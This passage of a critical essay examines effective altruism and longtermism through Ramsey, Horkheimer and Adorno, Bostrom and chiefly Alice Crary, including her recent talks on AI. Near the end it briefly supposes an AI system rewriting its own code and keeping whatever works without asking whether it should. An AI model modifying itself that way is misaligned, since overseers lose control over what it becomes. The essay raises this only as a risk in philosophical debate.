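Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had worked out most of the rest by 1928. In 1926 he showed how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities together from her choices between bets, nearly thirty years before Savage. Two years later he called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. Recht acknowledges part of this earlier work. In *The Bookmaker* (2024), a review of Nate Silver's book on gambling for The Point, he and Leif Weatherby credit modern Bayesian statistics to Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

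A defender of the Cold War genealogy can answer that coming first does not make Ramsey the source, since economics students learn expected utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern's successors and few of them read Ramsey. This is fair about the decision theory, but it does not extend to the ethics. Sidgwick was a major influence on Parfit, and Bostrom quotes Parfit at the start of his argument about extinction. Gleiberman notes that another utilitarian philosopher, J. J. C. Smart, was already calling it "temporally parochial" in 1973 to count future generations for less. This influence passed through philosophy departments and is much easier to document than any through RAND. Without RAND, longtermists would still have had their reasons for caring about the far future and, in Ramsey, a way of putting probabilities on it.

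The scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons during the Cold War also have a claim to be the movement's ancestors. Niels Bohr argued during the Second World War that the bomb made openness and negotiation necessary. Churchill thought him a security risk, and by 1950 he had lost all access to people in power. Von Neumann, whose committee recommended long-range nuclear missiles in 1954, received a medal from Eisenhower. Van Dongen suggests, only as a hypothesis, that von Neumann succeeded less because of his formal style than because his message confirmed what military and political leaders already believed. If he is right, early Cold War rationality was hawkish more because of its patrons than because of its mathematics, and others can use the mathematics without being hawkish.

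Effective altruists do look back to the scientists' side. The EA Forum's *History of existential risk* page lists a post by Haydn Belfield on the "cautionary tales" of Ellsberg and the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard pressed for an American bomb because he feared a German one, and Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans at RAND when many people there believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Germany turned out to have no bomb, and the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. Both men later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Belfield advises people who think they are in a race to build AI to check whether there really is one.

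## The charge of instrumental reason

In 1944, the year von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of games, Max Horkheimer gave a series of lectures at Columbia University on what he saw as a crisis of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, he expanded them into a book, whose later German title gave his complaint its usual name, the critique of instrumental reason. The weak links between RAND and Oxford do not weaken this critique, because it concerns what people can and cannot find out by reasoning in a certain way, regardless of where they learned to reason like that.

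### Subjective and objective reason

In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) writes that an ordinary man, asked what reason is, will say that reasonable things are useful things. Horkheimer calls this subjective reason. A person who reasons this way looks for the best means to some purpose and takes the purpose for granted. He says it is essentially "the ability to calculate probabilities" and so to match means to a given end. In an earlier essay, *End of Reason*, he had called it as indispensable in modern war as in business. Someone who works out which of two jobs pays better is using subjective reason. If she asks whether earning more is a good use of her life, she can use subjective reason only to work out whether it would help her get something else she wants.

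Philosophers from Plato to the German idealists held that the world has a rational order which includes human beings and their aims, and that a life is reasonable to the extent that it fits this order. Horkheimer calls this objective reason. He had spent much of the 1930s criticising metaphysics, and he credits subjective thinking with dissolving superstition, so he was not simply nostalgic for objective reason.

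He worries that if people conclude that reason cannot judge ends, the claim that justice is better than injustice will have the same standing as the claim that red is more beautiful than blue. People could then use reason to rank two aims only if both served a third. If a powerful group would gain from a dictatorship, the only rational objection anyone could make to its members would be that the plan might endanger their own interests.

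Effective altruists fit this description badly in two ways. First, subjective reason, as Horkheimer describes it, serves the self-preservation of a person or of the community she depends on, and someone who gives a tenth of her income to strangers abroad is serving neither. Preventing human extinction looks more like self-preservation, but longtermists give reasons for thinking survival worthwhile, and they count survival under a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe. Second, Horkheimer was attacking people who deny that ethical judgements can be true, such as Bertrand Russell, whom he quotes. Parfit spent much of his later career arguing that some things matter whether or not anyone wants them, so he sides with Horkheimer on this question.

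Horkheimer's remark about ranking aims fits much better. Greaves and MacAskill can rank asteroid surveys against bednets because both serve a third aim, saving as many lives as possible.

### Making unlike things comparable

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) use "enlightenment" to mean the whole advance of thought against fear and superstition, from Greek myth to modern science. They argue that this advance made people suspicious of anything that fails "the standard of calculability and utility". Modern society, they write, "makes dissimilar things comparable by reducing them to abstract quantities." Trade does this when it puts a price on both a coat and a month's bread, and whatever the price leaves out plays no part in the exchange. They write that enlightenment "amputates the incommensurable", meaning whatever has no common measure with other things.

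Horkheimer and Adorno give sacrifice as one example. In the Greek story, a hind dies on the altar in place of a king's daughter. The hind represents that one girl, and no other animal could take its place on that occasion, whereas a laboratory rabbit represents nobody and any other rabbit would serve as well. Horkheimer and Adorno don't claim that the older world was kinder, and they call magic "bloody untruth". They also call it a blessing that people's birth doesn't matter in the market, though they think people must in return shape themselves into whatever sells.

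Effective altruists are proud of a similar indifference to birth. In their calculations, a child in Malawi counts as much as a child in Oxford because only the length and quality of each life matter. If Horkheimer and Adorno are right, removing the Oxford child's privilege in this way also removes everything else about both children, including what other people have done to them and owe them.

Horkheimer's complaint about unexamined ends differs from the common complaint that effective altruists are cold, or that they put numbers on things that call for feeling. A donor who gives to whichever appeal moves her most is warm and does no calculation, but she has not examined her ends. A doctor who counts doses may have thought about the purpose of medicine for years. The usual reply to the charge of coldness is a good one: people count because they care about everyone they are counting. But it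 doesn't answer Horkheimer, or Alice Crary, who doubts that an impartial observer can even perceive what matters morally in a situation.

### The dispute over Nazism

Defenders of effective altruism have mostly answered Horkheimer and Adorno's larger thesis about why humanity was sinking into a new barbarism. One exchange followed the EA Forum post *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which blames fanatical ideologies for eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. The post uses "fanaticism" to mean moral certainty, hatred of an enemy group and readiness to use any means, which differs from the word's meaning in decision theory. A doctoral student in sociology objected in a comment that ideology also works through reasoning that appears neutral, and cited the Frankfurt School on how calculation had served war and domination.

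David Althaus, who co-wrote the post, replied that Nazism was a revolt against the Enlightenment. The Nazis burned books, put the leader's intuition above evidence and believed in a mysticism of blood and soil. He accused the Frankfurt School of using "rationality" in two senses. The Nazis ran their trains efficiently, but people had pursued goals efficiently since antiquity, and doing so is different from committing to follow the evidence. He also thought that a theory that treats every appeal to evidence as disguised domination cannot be refuted.

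The commenter then made the more modest claim that a society can keep its technical skill while losing the moral aims that once went with it. Althaus agreed that this happens, but he denied that anything in Enlightenment reason causes it and proposed more Enlightenment as the remedy.

The book partly supports each of them. Horkheimer and Adorno say that freedom is "inseparable from enlightenment thinking" and that they want to prepare a positive concept of enlightenment, so they are not enemies of reason. But they place the germ of the relapse inside enlightenment thinking, which Althaus denies. They knew about the pagan and nationalist myths but judged them a less important cause than enlightenment's own fear of truth. That is a large historical claim, and although they connect their chapter on antisemitism with the Institute's empirical research, much of the book consists of readings of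 the Odyssey, Kant and the Marquis de Sade.

Althaus's observation that barbarism is older than modernity does not refute Horkheimer and Adorno, because their "enlightenment" already includes Greek myth. However, it is hard to think of evidence that would count against a concept that broad. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure in the Frankfurt School's next generation, made a related objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that they had condemned reason so completely that they left themselves no rational basis for criticising society.

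The charge against effective altruism depends only on the narrower claim that people who use a common measure lose sight of what it cannot record. That claim could be true even if Horkheimer and Adorno were wrong about Nazism.

### MacAskill's history of abolition

James Kent and Michael Lazarus apply Frankfurt School ideas to effective altruism in *What We Owe the Past* (2023), an essay in the journal Logos. The essay criticizes *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill's popular case for longtermism. MacAskill says that effective altruists rely on "evidence and reason". Kent and Lazarus object that he never asks what evidence and reason are, and that he treats reason as a neutral faculty that processes neutral data. They argue that concepts have a history and carry ideology, and that MacAskill takes only some kinds of data seriously. They call his approach positivist and say it can only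 produce more of the same, because it starts from ideas that people with power already approve of.

Kent and Lazarus's best evidence is MacAskill's long chapter on the British abolition of slavery, which he uses to show that activists can change a civilisation's values. He rejects the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that slavery had stopped being profitable as capitalism developed. According to Kent and Lazarus, the word "capitalism" appears in MacAskill's book only in the title of Williams's book. MacAskill's hero is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery. His source, a biography by Marcus Rediker, presents Lay's abolitionism as part of a rejection of marketplace values, which MacAskill leaves out. He also cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn called his own findings consistent with a strong version of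 Williams's thesis.

These criticisms are fair, but they have limited force. Kent and Lazarus admit that there are many reasons to question Williams, and Lay could have hated the market and still changed people's minds. (They also get the title of Williams's book, *Capitalism and Slavery*, wrong every time.) The omission matters more for what MacAskill recommends. If slavery ended because people changed their minds, a donor who wants moral progress should fund persuasion and research. If it ended because of changes in how people made their living, or because enslaved people resisted, she might do better to support a union or a political party, which MacAskill's chapter gives readers little reason to consider.

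Kent and Lazarus want a different relation to the past from MacAskill's. He ends his book with the Aymara language, whose speakers place the past in front of them and the future behind, and he compares planning to walking backwards into unknown terrain. This reminds Kent and Lazarus of the critic Walter Benjamin's "angel of history", which a storm called progress blows backwards into the future as it stares at a growing pile of wreckage. MacAskill looks back for lessons, whereas Benjamin looked for the hopes of people who had lost, which he thought the living could still take up. Horkheimer and Adorno similarly said that what was at stake in their own project was "the fulfillment of past hopes".

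The two critics take from Adorno's 1963 lectures the idea that morality can shrink to a kind of personal administration, in which the individual learns which charity to support and whom to vote for but never asks whether society leaves her able to act well. They say very little about what she should do instead. Adorno would not have minded this, since he complained in the same lectures that people constantly face demands to act and get no time to think. A parent whose child has malaria may find the lack of practical guidance harder to accept.

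### Bostrom's ripples

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021), in *Calamity Theory*, find a clearer case of calculation that leaves out what cannot be compared. They begin with Bostrom's 2002 essay defining existential risk. His definition excludes genocide, as a local disaster, and also world wars and slavery, because humanity could recover from them. Bostrom wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst such events are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he published a graph of world population and commented that two world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on it.

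Schuster and Woods borrow Adorno's suggestion that "humanity" can become jargon, a word that seems to include everyone and so conceals who is hungry and who has plenty. They also dislike Bostrom's habit of arguing by typology. He sorts existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but in their view listing categories doesn't justify choosing them.

Some of this is unfair. Bostrom calls these events tragic for the people affected, and classifying a disaster as recoverable does not mean calling it acceptable. Schuster and Woods propose that genocide is existential because its perpetrators try to remake the human condition permanently, but this makes the term too broad to distinguish the dangers Bostrom wanted to study. They are right about the graph, though. Bostrom chose to plot total population, so the graph represents the size of a disaster by the dip it causes, and the Holocaust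 hardly caused one. The definition also stops being harmless once donors rank causes by expected value, because a disaster that humanity can recover from will usually score far below one that it cannot.

### Whether effective altruists examine their ends

Put together, the critics' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone who reasons by expected value can find the best means to an end, but she cannot show in this way that the end is worth pursuing.
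2. Effective altruists do not examine their ends in any other way.
3. People who do not examine their ends take them over from the society around them.
4. So effective altruists' recommendations serve the ends of existing society, whatever they intend.

Premise 1 is true, and a decision theorist would say the same about the axioms of utility. Premise 2 is false as stated. Effective altruists constantly argue about whether extra happy lives make the world better, how much animals matter and what makes a life go well. Some of their answers, such as the view that chickens in factory farms have a strong claim on charity, hardly came from the surrounding society. *Control Group*, a critical essay on effective altruism and technology in the newsletter Ever Not Quite, grants that the movement debates moral standing, wellbeing and uncertainty with care.

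Kent and Lazarus also come close to granting that effective altruists examine their ends. They discuss MacAskill's defence of the total utilitarian's view of population, and complain that his arguments all stay inside utilitarianism and ignore Rawls, Kant and Aristotle. This accuses him of examining an end too narrowly, which is different from failing to examine it. The complaint is also only partly right, because plenty of people who aren't utilitarians would accept one of the premises in this debate, that a world gets better if everyone in it becomes happier and some more happy people join them.

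A critic can amend premise 2 to say that effective altruists examine only ends that they can add up. *Control Group* similarly observes that their answers tend to be quantities, and it traces this habit to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson. In 1725 Hutcheson wrote that the good a person does equals the sum of her benevolence and self-love, multiplied by her ability. If self-love plays no part, her benevolence is the good she does divided by her ability, so a poor woman who does as much good as a man with twice her means shows twice his benevolence. Hutcheson was trying to measure motives, whereas MacAskill's scale for lives, from −100 to +100, measures only how well a life goes for the person living it.

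The best evidence for the amended premise is how effective altruists handle moral uncertainty. MacAskill and others propose that someone torn between moral theories should treat her doubt much as she would treat doubt about the weather. For each theory, she multiplies the probability that it is true by how strongly it favours an action, then adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. She is therefore maximising a sum even if she doubts that morality works that way. Supporters of the method have suggested voting rules for theories that do not yield comparable quantities, but these rules also rank the actions.

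The amended premise is still a little too strong, because many effective altruists accept constraints that they don't include in the expected-value calculation, such as a ban on committing fraud for charity. But a constraint only removes options. A donor who has ruled out fraud still has to choose among thousands of honest charities, so the amended premise is about right for ranking causes.

### Reparations or bednets

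The foundation in the earlier example could save 200 people by spending its $800,000 on bednets. Campaigners might ask it for the same sum to press a government to compensate the descendants of people it once enslaved. The money would give the campaign a 2% chance of success that it would not otherwise have, and if it succeeded, each of the 50,000 claimants would receive $10,000. An analyst judges that giving a claimant $10,000 does one-fiftieth as much good as saving a life. Success is then worth 1,000 lives, and the campaign has an expected value of 20 lives, a tenth of the bednets' value. It would need a 20% chance of success to match the bednets.

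The analyst might ask whether injustice is bad apart from the suffering it causes, and decide that a payment that repairs a wrong is worth three times as much as an ordinary one. The campaign's value then rises to 60 lives. She has questioned her ends, so a critic who says she never does is mistaken.

But suppose that a different campaign, with the same chance of success, would get the government to pay $10,000 each to 150,000 equally poor people who have no claim against it. By her figures this is also worth 60 lives, so she should be indifferent between the two campaigns. The claimants would object that the government still owes them what it owed before, and they would be right, because generosity to someone else does not repay a debt. A claim to reparation holds between particular people because of something that happened between them. The analyst's multiplier can give the claim more or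 less weight, but it cannot represent that relationship, so the claimants become as replaceable as the laboratory rabbit.

The critic's position is also open to objection, because the foundation enslaved nobody. The government's debt gives the foundation a reason to help the claimants collect, but the foundation must weigh that reason against 200 lives. Many of the people who would sleep under the nets also live in countries with their own claims against former colonial powers. If the critic would fund the campaign at a 2% chance of success, she should say whether she would still fund it at one in a million. Almost nobody would, so she too is considering probabilities and stakes, even if she refuses to name a rate of exchange.

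She can reply that people often weigh unlike things without a common unit. A couple deciding whether to move abroad for work or stay near an ailing parent do not first score both on one scale. If they go, they may feel they still owe the parent something. *Control Group* ends with a similar thought from the Greek tragedians, that one good must often triumph over another. A foundation that took this view might still buy the bednets, but it would not treat the matter as closed just because the campaign had scored 60 and lost. It might, for example, lend the claimants its name or give evidence on their behalf.

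The critics conclude that the ranking serves the existing order. In this case it does leave the government unchallenged, but only because the campaign is unlikely to succeed. If its chance of success were 25%, the analyst's original figures would favour the campaign over the bednets. The formula therefore has no built-in bias against political change. A bias can enter earlier, when someone decides which probabilities are reliable enough to use, because researchers can test bednets in trials but cannot test a campaign that will happen only once. An analyst who insists on trial evidence will keep buying bednets whatever she thinks of the government. Longtermists cannot cite the lack of trial evidence as a reason to leave out political change, since anyone who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's untested figure for AI safety could also make an estimate for reparations.

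## Alice Crary's objection to impartial calculation

In February 2020 animal advocates met in Miami to discuss animal law and policy. Some ran sanctuaries, vegan education programmes or campaigns against factory farming, and they said that effective altruists were damaging their work. Donors who followed the movement's principles had stopped funding them, or had pushed them towards projects that didn't fit their missions. Alice Crary, who teaches philosophy at the New School for Social Research, came away convinced that the movement needed a thorough philosophical critique. She gave one that June in an Oxford talk, *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (2020), and developed it in an essay, *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021). Both make three criticisms, the last of which she considers the most important.

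### The institutional critique

Crary takes the first criticism, the "institutional critique", from other writers, among them the economist Angus Deaton. They object that effective altruists concentrate on single actions with quick results, such as handing out medicine, and neglect coordinated efforts to change the institutions that keep people ill or poor. The movement's tools encourage this focus. An analyst can use quality-adjusted life years, each worth one year in perfect health, to compare sparing ten people AIDS with sparing a hundred people severe arthritis, but nobody has a comparable unit for the founding of a trade union. Critics call this preference for whatever is easy to measure "measurability bias" and think it politically dangerous because it hides the causes of misery and weakens the people trying to remove them.

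Crary's main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates animal charities on effective altruist principles. It gave nine organisations one of its two highest ratings for 2019, and at least eight of them work on farmed animals. The group defends this focus on the grounds that people kill 3,400 farm animals for every dog or cat that shelters kill worldwide, yet farm animals attract only a small fraction of donations. Six of the eight charities mainly seek better conditions within industrial farming. The other two, the Good Food Institute and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, aim more at changing the system. The evaluators say they have more confidence in their estimates of what welfare reforms achieve in the short term than in any estimate of what systemic change might achieve later.

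Crary fears that such reforms help a cruel industry survive. She also says the raters disparage groups whose results they can't easily count, such as vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods that work through churches and local markets, or activists resisting the spread of factory farms in the Global South.

Crary's figures are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. She doesn't say how many charities of each kind the evaluators considered, so six out of eight could reflect a bias, the mix of candidates, or a correct judgement that welfare campaigns do more for animals. The evaluators' own explanation is better evidence, since they more or less admit that they prefer what they can measure.

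Effective altruists have mostly accepted the criticism and said they can fix the problem. Crary reports that Brian Berkey and others concede that some programmes have relied too heavily on the kind of evidence randomised trials provide. Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer say that effective altruists should also assess tactics "within and across social movements" and learn how to do so from history and political theory. Jeff McMahan goes further and calls effective altruism independent of any theoretical commitments. If that is right, nothing in it could rule out working for structural change.

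Crary has become more critical of these replies. In the 2020 talk she said they hit their mark, in 2021 she called them valid to some extent, and by 2023 she thought they fell flat. She has never rested her case on the institutional critique alone, though the philosopher Brian Leiter calls it the really decisive one in *Against Effective Altruism*, a short Leiter Reports post about her essay.

Crary's charge of measurability bias is decisive only against charity raters, if against anyone. The expected-value rule itself has no bias against political change, as the reparations case showed. Nor does the charge apply to longtermists, who rank AI safety above bednets without any trial evidence.

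### What a detached observer misses

The second criticism concerns moral knowledge. Henry Sidgwick wrote of judging from "the point of view of the universe", and Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek used the phrase as a book title. From that point of view, it makes no difference who is helped or who helps. A toddler drowning in a pond beside the road has the same claim on a passer-by as a child dying of a preventable disease on another continent.

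Critics of this outlook usually start from Bernard Williams, who in 1973 imagined an unemployed chemist called George. George opposes chemical weapons, but a colleague can get him a job developing them, and someone more zealous will take it if he refuses. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity by requiring him to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation. Effective altruists have answered that it is self-indulgent to avoid moral compromise while other people suffer.

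Crary finds this answer understandable but thinks there is a better objection. She argues that people who step back from all their attachments can no longer recognise what matters, and will read into the situation whatever morality they already favour. Crary draws here on a group of women who worked in Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and Elizabeth Anscombe.

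Foot's 1958 discussion of the word "rude" shows how the argument works. A remark is rude if it gives offence by showing a lack of respect, so calling it rude both describes and condemns it. Rude remarks have no sound or grammar in common, so a listener has to understand what respect means to the people in the room to pick them out. Murdoch's best-known example, which Crary doesn't use in the essay, is a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law noisy and common, but after making an effort to look at her more justly, she comes to find her spontaneous and fresh. The daughter-in-law has behaved the same way throughout. Murdoch thought the woman might now be seeing the truth, and that she reached it through something closer to love than to neutrality.

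If Foot and Murdoch are right, values are part of the world, but only someone with a trained sensibility can perceive them. This is a minority view in analytic philosophy. Crary suggests that the rival picture persists partly because of ideology, since its arguments are not obviously better. On the movement's online forum, one commenter on *Alice Crary’s philosophical-institutional critique of EA*, a sympathetic summary of her talk, objects that consequentialism doesn't fail merely because some philosophers reject it, and another says that she takes her own view of morality for granted. The commenters are right that in these texts she mostly points to other people's arguments, though she had defended the view herself in earlier books.

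An effective altruist could also accept everything Foot and Murdoch say about perception and still count harms. Seeing what a cage does to a hen may take sympathy and experience, but someone who has seen it can still ask how many hens are in cages.

### Why "most good" is supposed to be confused

Crary answers that some of what an engaged person perceives can't be included in a total. She follows a 1985 paper in which Foot argued that other people's welfare is the aim of one virtue, benevolence, while justice aims to give people what they are owed. Foot concluded that welfare is an end that "we have found … within morality", not a good state of affairs by which to judge morality from outside.

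Suppose a woman owes $4,000 to a friend who would hardly miss it, and the same money would save a life if spent on bednets. The woman repays her friend. A consequentialist might say that she did less good than she could have, even if he approves of people who keep their word. Crary would say that if repayment was the right response, its result is morally the best one, and calling it worse makes no sense. On her account, nobody can judge which outcome contains more good from a standpoint outside both justice and benevolence.

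This goes too far. A person has died who could have lived, and most people would say that doing the right thing had a terrible consequence. Crary can allow the woman to regret the death, since benevolence will make her notice it, but calling the outcome "best" suggests that there is nothing to regret. Foot's argument supports the more modest conclusion that no single scale can measure both the debt and the death, which is still a problem for anyone who promises to do the most good overall.

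A reader on the forum replies to the talk that effective altruists don't base their whole lives on impartial calculation. He says they look after their children and pay their debts, and try to do the most good only with the money and time left over. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who said that he wouldn't steal for a good charity or skip an important family event to save time for his work.

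This deals with the debt to the friend, but it works less well for a donor whose fortune came from underpaid labour or stolen land, because some of what she considers spare may already belong to other people. Crary complains that effective altruists hardly ever ask how their audience came to have so much to give away, and that complaint is clearly relevant to the argument here.

### The composite critique

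Crary then uses the second criticism to strengthen the first. Following the philosopher Peter Winch, she holds that people can't identify an action without understanding its meaning. A raised arm is a vote only where there are rules about voting. Social life consists of such actions, so researchers who want to describe it need some sense of what people are doing and of whether they treat each other fairly. Feminist and anti-racist writers add that people can recognize some injustices only if they appreciate what the victims have suffered. In the talk, Crary also cites Horkheimer and Adorno as allies against purely instrumental thinking.

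If Crary is right, effective altruists can't correct their measurability bias by borrowing tools from sociology, as Sebo and Singer propose. They would still apply those tools from an impartial standpoint, and so miss what the movements are fighting about.

The history of sexual harassment supports Crary up to a point, because in this case engaged understanding came before measurement. Until the 1970s the offence had no common name, and women who left their jobs because of it might give "personal reasons". A survey of job satisfaction would have found some unhappy employees without identifying the wrong they had in common. Women worked that out by comparing their experiences, with a good deal of anger. Once they had named the offence, researchers could count it, and the counts helped the women's campaign.

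Crary resists this sort of division of labour. She says the effects of political action do not obey "merely causal laws" and belong to the unpredictable realm of politics. But unpredictable effects are still effects, and Crary herself grants that welfare reforms can reduce the pain of many animals and might even hasten the end of factory farming, though she warns that they might instead prolong it. She recommends efforts that take account of the economic forces behind the farms, because only those "have a shot at being more than accidentally effective". That is a claim about which programme works better, and it requires some way of judging effectiveness.

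### When engaged observers disagree

Imagine a donor who consults two people with long experience of farm animals. One runs a sanctuary, has watched hens recover from cages, and wants the money to go to a campaign against cages now. The other organises people who live beside an industrial pig farm. He thinks cage reforms will make the industry respectable, and wants the money to go to his neighbours' fight against it. Both are personally involved, know the history, and have listened to the people and animals who suffer.

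Crary's essays give the donor good reasons to consult these two before a spreadsheet, but no guidance on what to do next. Crary writes that a just understanding must begin from the suffering of the marginalised, but here the marginalised include both the hens and the neighbours.

A follower of Murdoch would tell all three to keep looking and try to see what the others see. People on juries and hiring committees do something similar, and it often works. The expected-value formula doesn't guarantee agreement either, since two people can put very different probabilities into it.

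Numbers would still help the donor. If the organiser thinks that cage reform would delay the end of factory farming by ten years and the sanctuary owner thinks it would cause no delay, they might be able to settle the question by studying earlier reforms. Outsiders can also challenge an explicit estimate more easily than a claim to see more clearly than other people. A charity rater who relied on her sensibility could disappoint just as many applicants as one who relied on trials, and those applicants would have less basis for an appeal.

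### Whether numbers can still count

Crary's sources don't commit her to treating saving five people as no better than saving one, which would be a serious objection to her position if they did. In 1967 Foot described a doctor with a scarce drug who can save either one patient who needs the whole supply or five who each need a fifth of it. Foot thought it obvious that the doctor should save the five. Anscombe disagreed, arguing that if he saves the one, none of the five can complain that he wronged them. But she accepted that "there are more of them" is a perfectly intelligible reason for saving the five, and denied only that he acts badly if he doesn't act on it.

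Two of the philosophers Crary relies on disagreed about how much numbers matter, but neither dismissed them entirely. Crary uses numbers herself when she cites the billions of animals that factory farmers kill each year. Her argument rules out measuring all values on a single scale, but it lets people compare amounts of one value. Someone choosing between two malaria programmes can still ask which saves more children, provided she has first judged that the situation calls for saving lives. Crary's argument is thus compatible with much of what charity evaluators do, which is a bigger concession than the tone of the essays suggests.

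### Dissolving population ethics

One forum reader found it telling that the 2021 essay never discussed longtermism. Crary took up the subject in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She says longtermists add two claims to ordinary effective altruism: that humanity has reached a uniquely dangerous and promising moment, and that each additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. Philosophers call the denial of the second claim the intuition of neutrality.

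Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, has also criticised longtermists. He doubts that the present is as pivotal as they think, and would rather help people out of poverty, which will have been worth doing whether or not they are right. Crary thinks he does not address the basic mistake. In her view, neither side of the neutrality debate is right, because nobody can sensibly ask in the abstract whether more happy people would be a moral gain. Population ethicists assume that a detached account of lifetime wellbeing can settle which actions are right. She says that if they gave up that assumption, their puzzles would disappear, and so would the longtermists' calculations.

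One harder puzzle is that a large change in climate policy eventually changes which people exist. People born into a ruined climate in 2300 could not complain that a better policy would have improved their lives, because under that policy they would never have been born. This problem, which Parfit made famous, is worse for someone who thinks about what people owe each other than for a utilitarian, who can compare the two populations. Crary wants a just future for people who do not yet exist, so she needs to say who is wronged if they don't get one. She might answer that duties can be owed to a community, such as an Indigenous nation, that survives as its members change. That answer is promising, and it is also a contribution to population ethics.

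In 2026 Crary used one of the field's own puzzles, the "Repugnant Conclusion", against longtermists who add up wellbeing. She objected that they must accept that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members live well. She can fairly use this against people who accept the method. But if comparing these populations is as empty as she said in 2023, she can't also say that longtermists get the comparison wrong.

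Even a complete dissolution would leave part of the longtermist argument in place. Greaves and MacAskill worry about how badly future people would live under a permanent AI dictatorship, and that worry does not depend on whether extra lives are good.

Crary says in a note that she does not distinguish weak longtermism from strong, and that her argument applies to both. Her criticism of the method may well apply to both, but her complaint that huge numbers of possible people outweigh present suffering applies mainly to the strong version.

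### Climate change below AI

Crary's most concrete evidence comes from two popular books, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and *The Precipice* (2020) by his Oxford colleague Toby Ord. Both men think global heating is unlikely to end humanity. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15 degrees of warming. Ord calls 13 degrees an unprecedented global calamity, though not an existential catastrophe. Crary finds it appalling to care so much whether heating would kill everyone or "only" billions. She points out that climate change is already killing and displacing people, disproportionately Indigenous and racialised groups who did little to cause it.

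Ord estimates that unaligned AI has about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and climate change about one in a thousand. He says environmental damage is more likely to contribute indirectly, by creating political instability that makes other disasters more likely. Crary sees no reason why an indirect contribution should make environmental damage less urgent.

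She is right about this, even if one accepts expected-value reasoning. If the risk from everything else were 16% in a stable climate and 18% in a disrupted one, climate change would add two percentage points, twenty times Ord's direct figure. That would still be only a fifth of his figure for AI. Effective altruists also put AI first because far fewer people work on it, so an extra dollar should go further. Crary doesn't discuss this reason. She suspects that longtermists prefer AI because it looks like something they can tackle with their existing tools, whereas dealing with the climate would take new values and great social change.

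AI appears in the essay only as an item in this ranking. Crary calls it "renegade" or "deviant" and refers to a robot takeover, but she examines no argument that one could happen. She also describes the danger as AI "unaligned with liberal values". Researchers normally use "misaligned" in a more basic sense, for a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, so a dictator's AI could be misaligned too.

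### Why the movement prospers

Crary thinks effective altruism and longtermism succeed because they suit rich people. Singer has praised Bill Gates and Warren Buffett as the greatest effective altruists in history, and he and MacAskill have encouraged graduates to take well-paid jobs so they can give more away. Billionaires who hear this learn that their wealth qualifies them to rescue humanity, and nobody asks how they became rich.

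Crary calls the result moral corruption, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's term for distorted ways of thinking that people can fall into in good faith. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after its Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation. Crary treats this as a side issue because she thinks the corruption would remain even if every donor obeyed the law.

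Crary's explanation of effective altruism's success is plausible, because a movement that told rich people to give up their businesses would probably raise less money from them. But her evidence, a list of donors and flattering remarks, doesn't show how much of that success came from the movement's fit with capitalism and how much came from people finding its arguments convincing. To separate the two, she would need to look at equally convenient doctrines that failed, or at donors who gave against their interests.

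### Her recent talks on AI

Since 2023 Crary has turned from charity to AI. In October 2024 she and Émile Torres hosted the New School for Social Research's *How (Not) to Build a Bunker* (2024), a symposium against "AI apocalypticism" and the rush to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match human intelligence in most domains. A year later she gave a lecture in Dublin accusing longtermists of complicity in the harms AI companies cause, according to the abstract of UCD's *If you’re not outraged about AI, you’re not paying attention* (2025). Her list of publications gives the printed version a new title, "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI".

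In remarks to the Oxford Union, Crary (2026) said that longtermism serves both "doomers", who fear AGI, and "accelerationists", who want it as fast as possible. Both, she argued, can present it as humanity's greatest enterprise, and so excuse exploited workers, biased algorithms and the water and energy that data centres consume. She developed the charge six weeks later in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), a talk in the Netherlands. She said that doomers use "AI safety" to mean only the danger of a rogue AGI, and that they often try to block regulation of other harms. As evidence she quoted a remark that racial justice and similar issues are less "existentially serious" than machines taking over. This is evidence of how someone ranks the dangers, but it doesn't show that anyone has blocked a law.

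Crary mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, wants the United States to halt AI research and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. This is an awkward case for her account, because an AI company could hardly use as cover a proposal that would put it out of business. She may still be right about philosophers and executives who say that AGI is dangerous and that they should therefore be the ones to build it.

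In her talk in the Netherlands, Crary also makes an argument about what AI systems can do, which does not appear in the two essays. Some people expect language models to improve themselves and set off explosive technological growth. Crary replies that this would require agency, which involves the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She sees no reason to expect that ability from models that respond to how often expressions occur in their data.

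She spends only a paragraph on this and doesn't mention that developers also train the models by rewarding them for completing tasks. A program can propose changes to its own code, test them and keep whatever works without evaluating whether it should, and a system that never evaluates this might be more dangerous as a result.

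## The TESCREAL argument from eugenics and utopia

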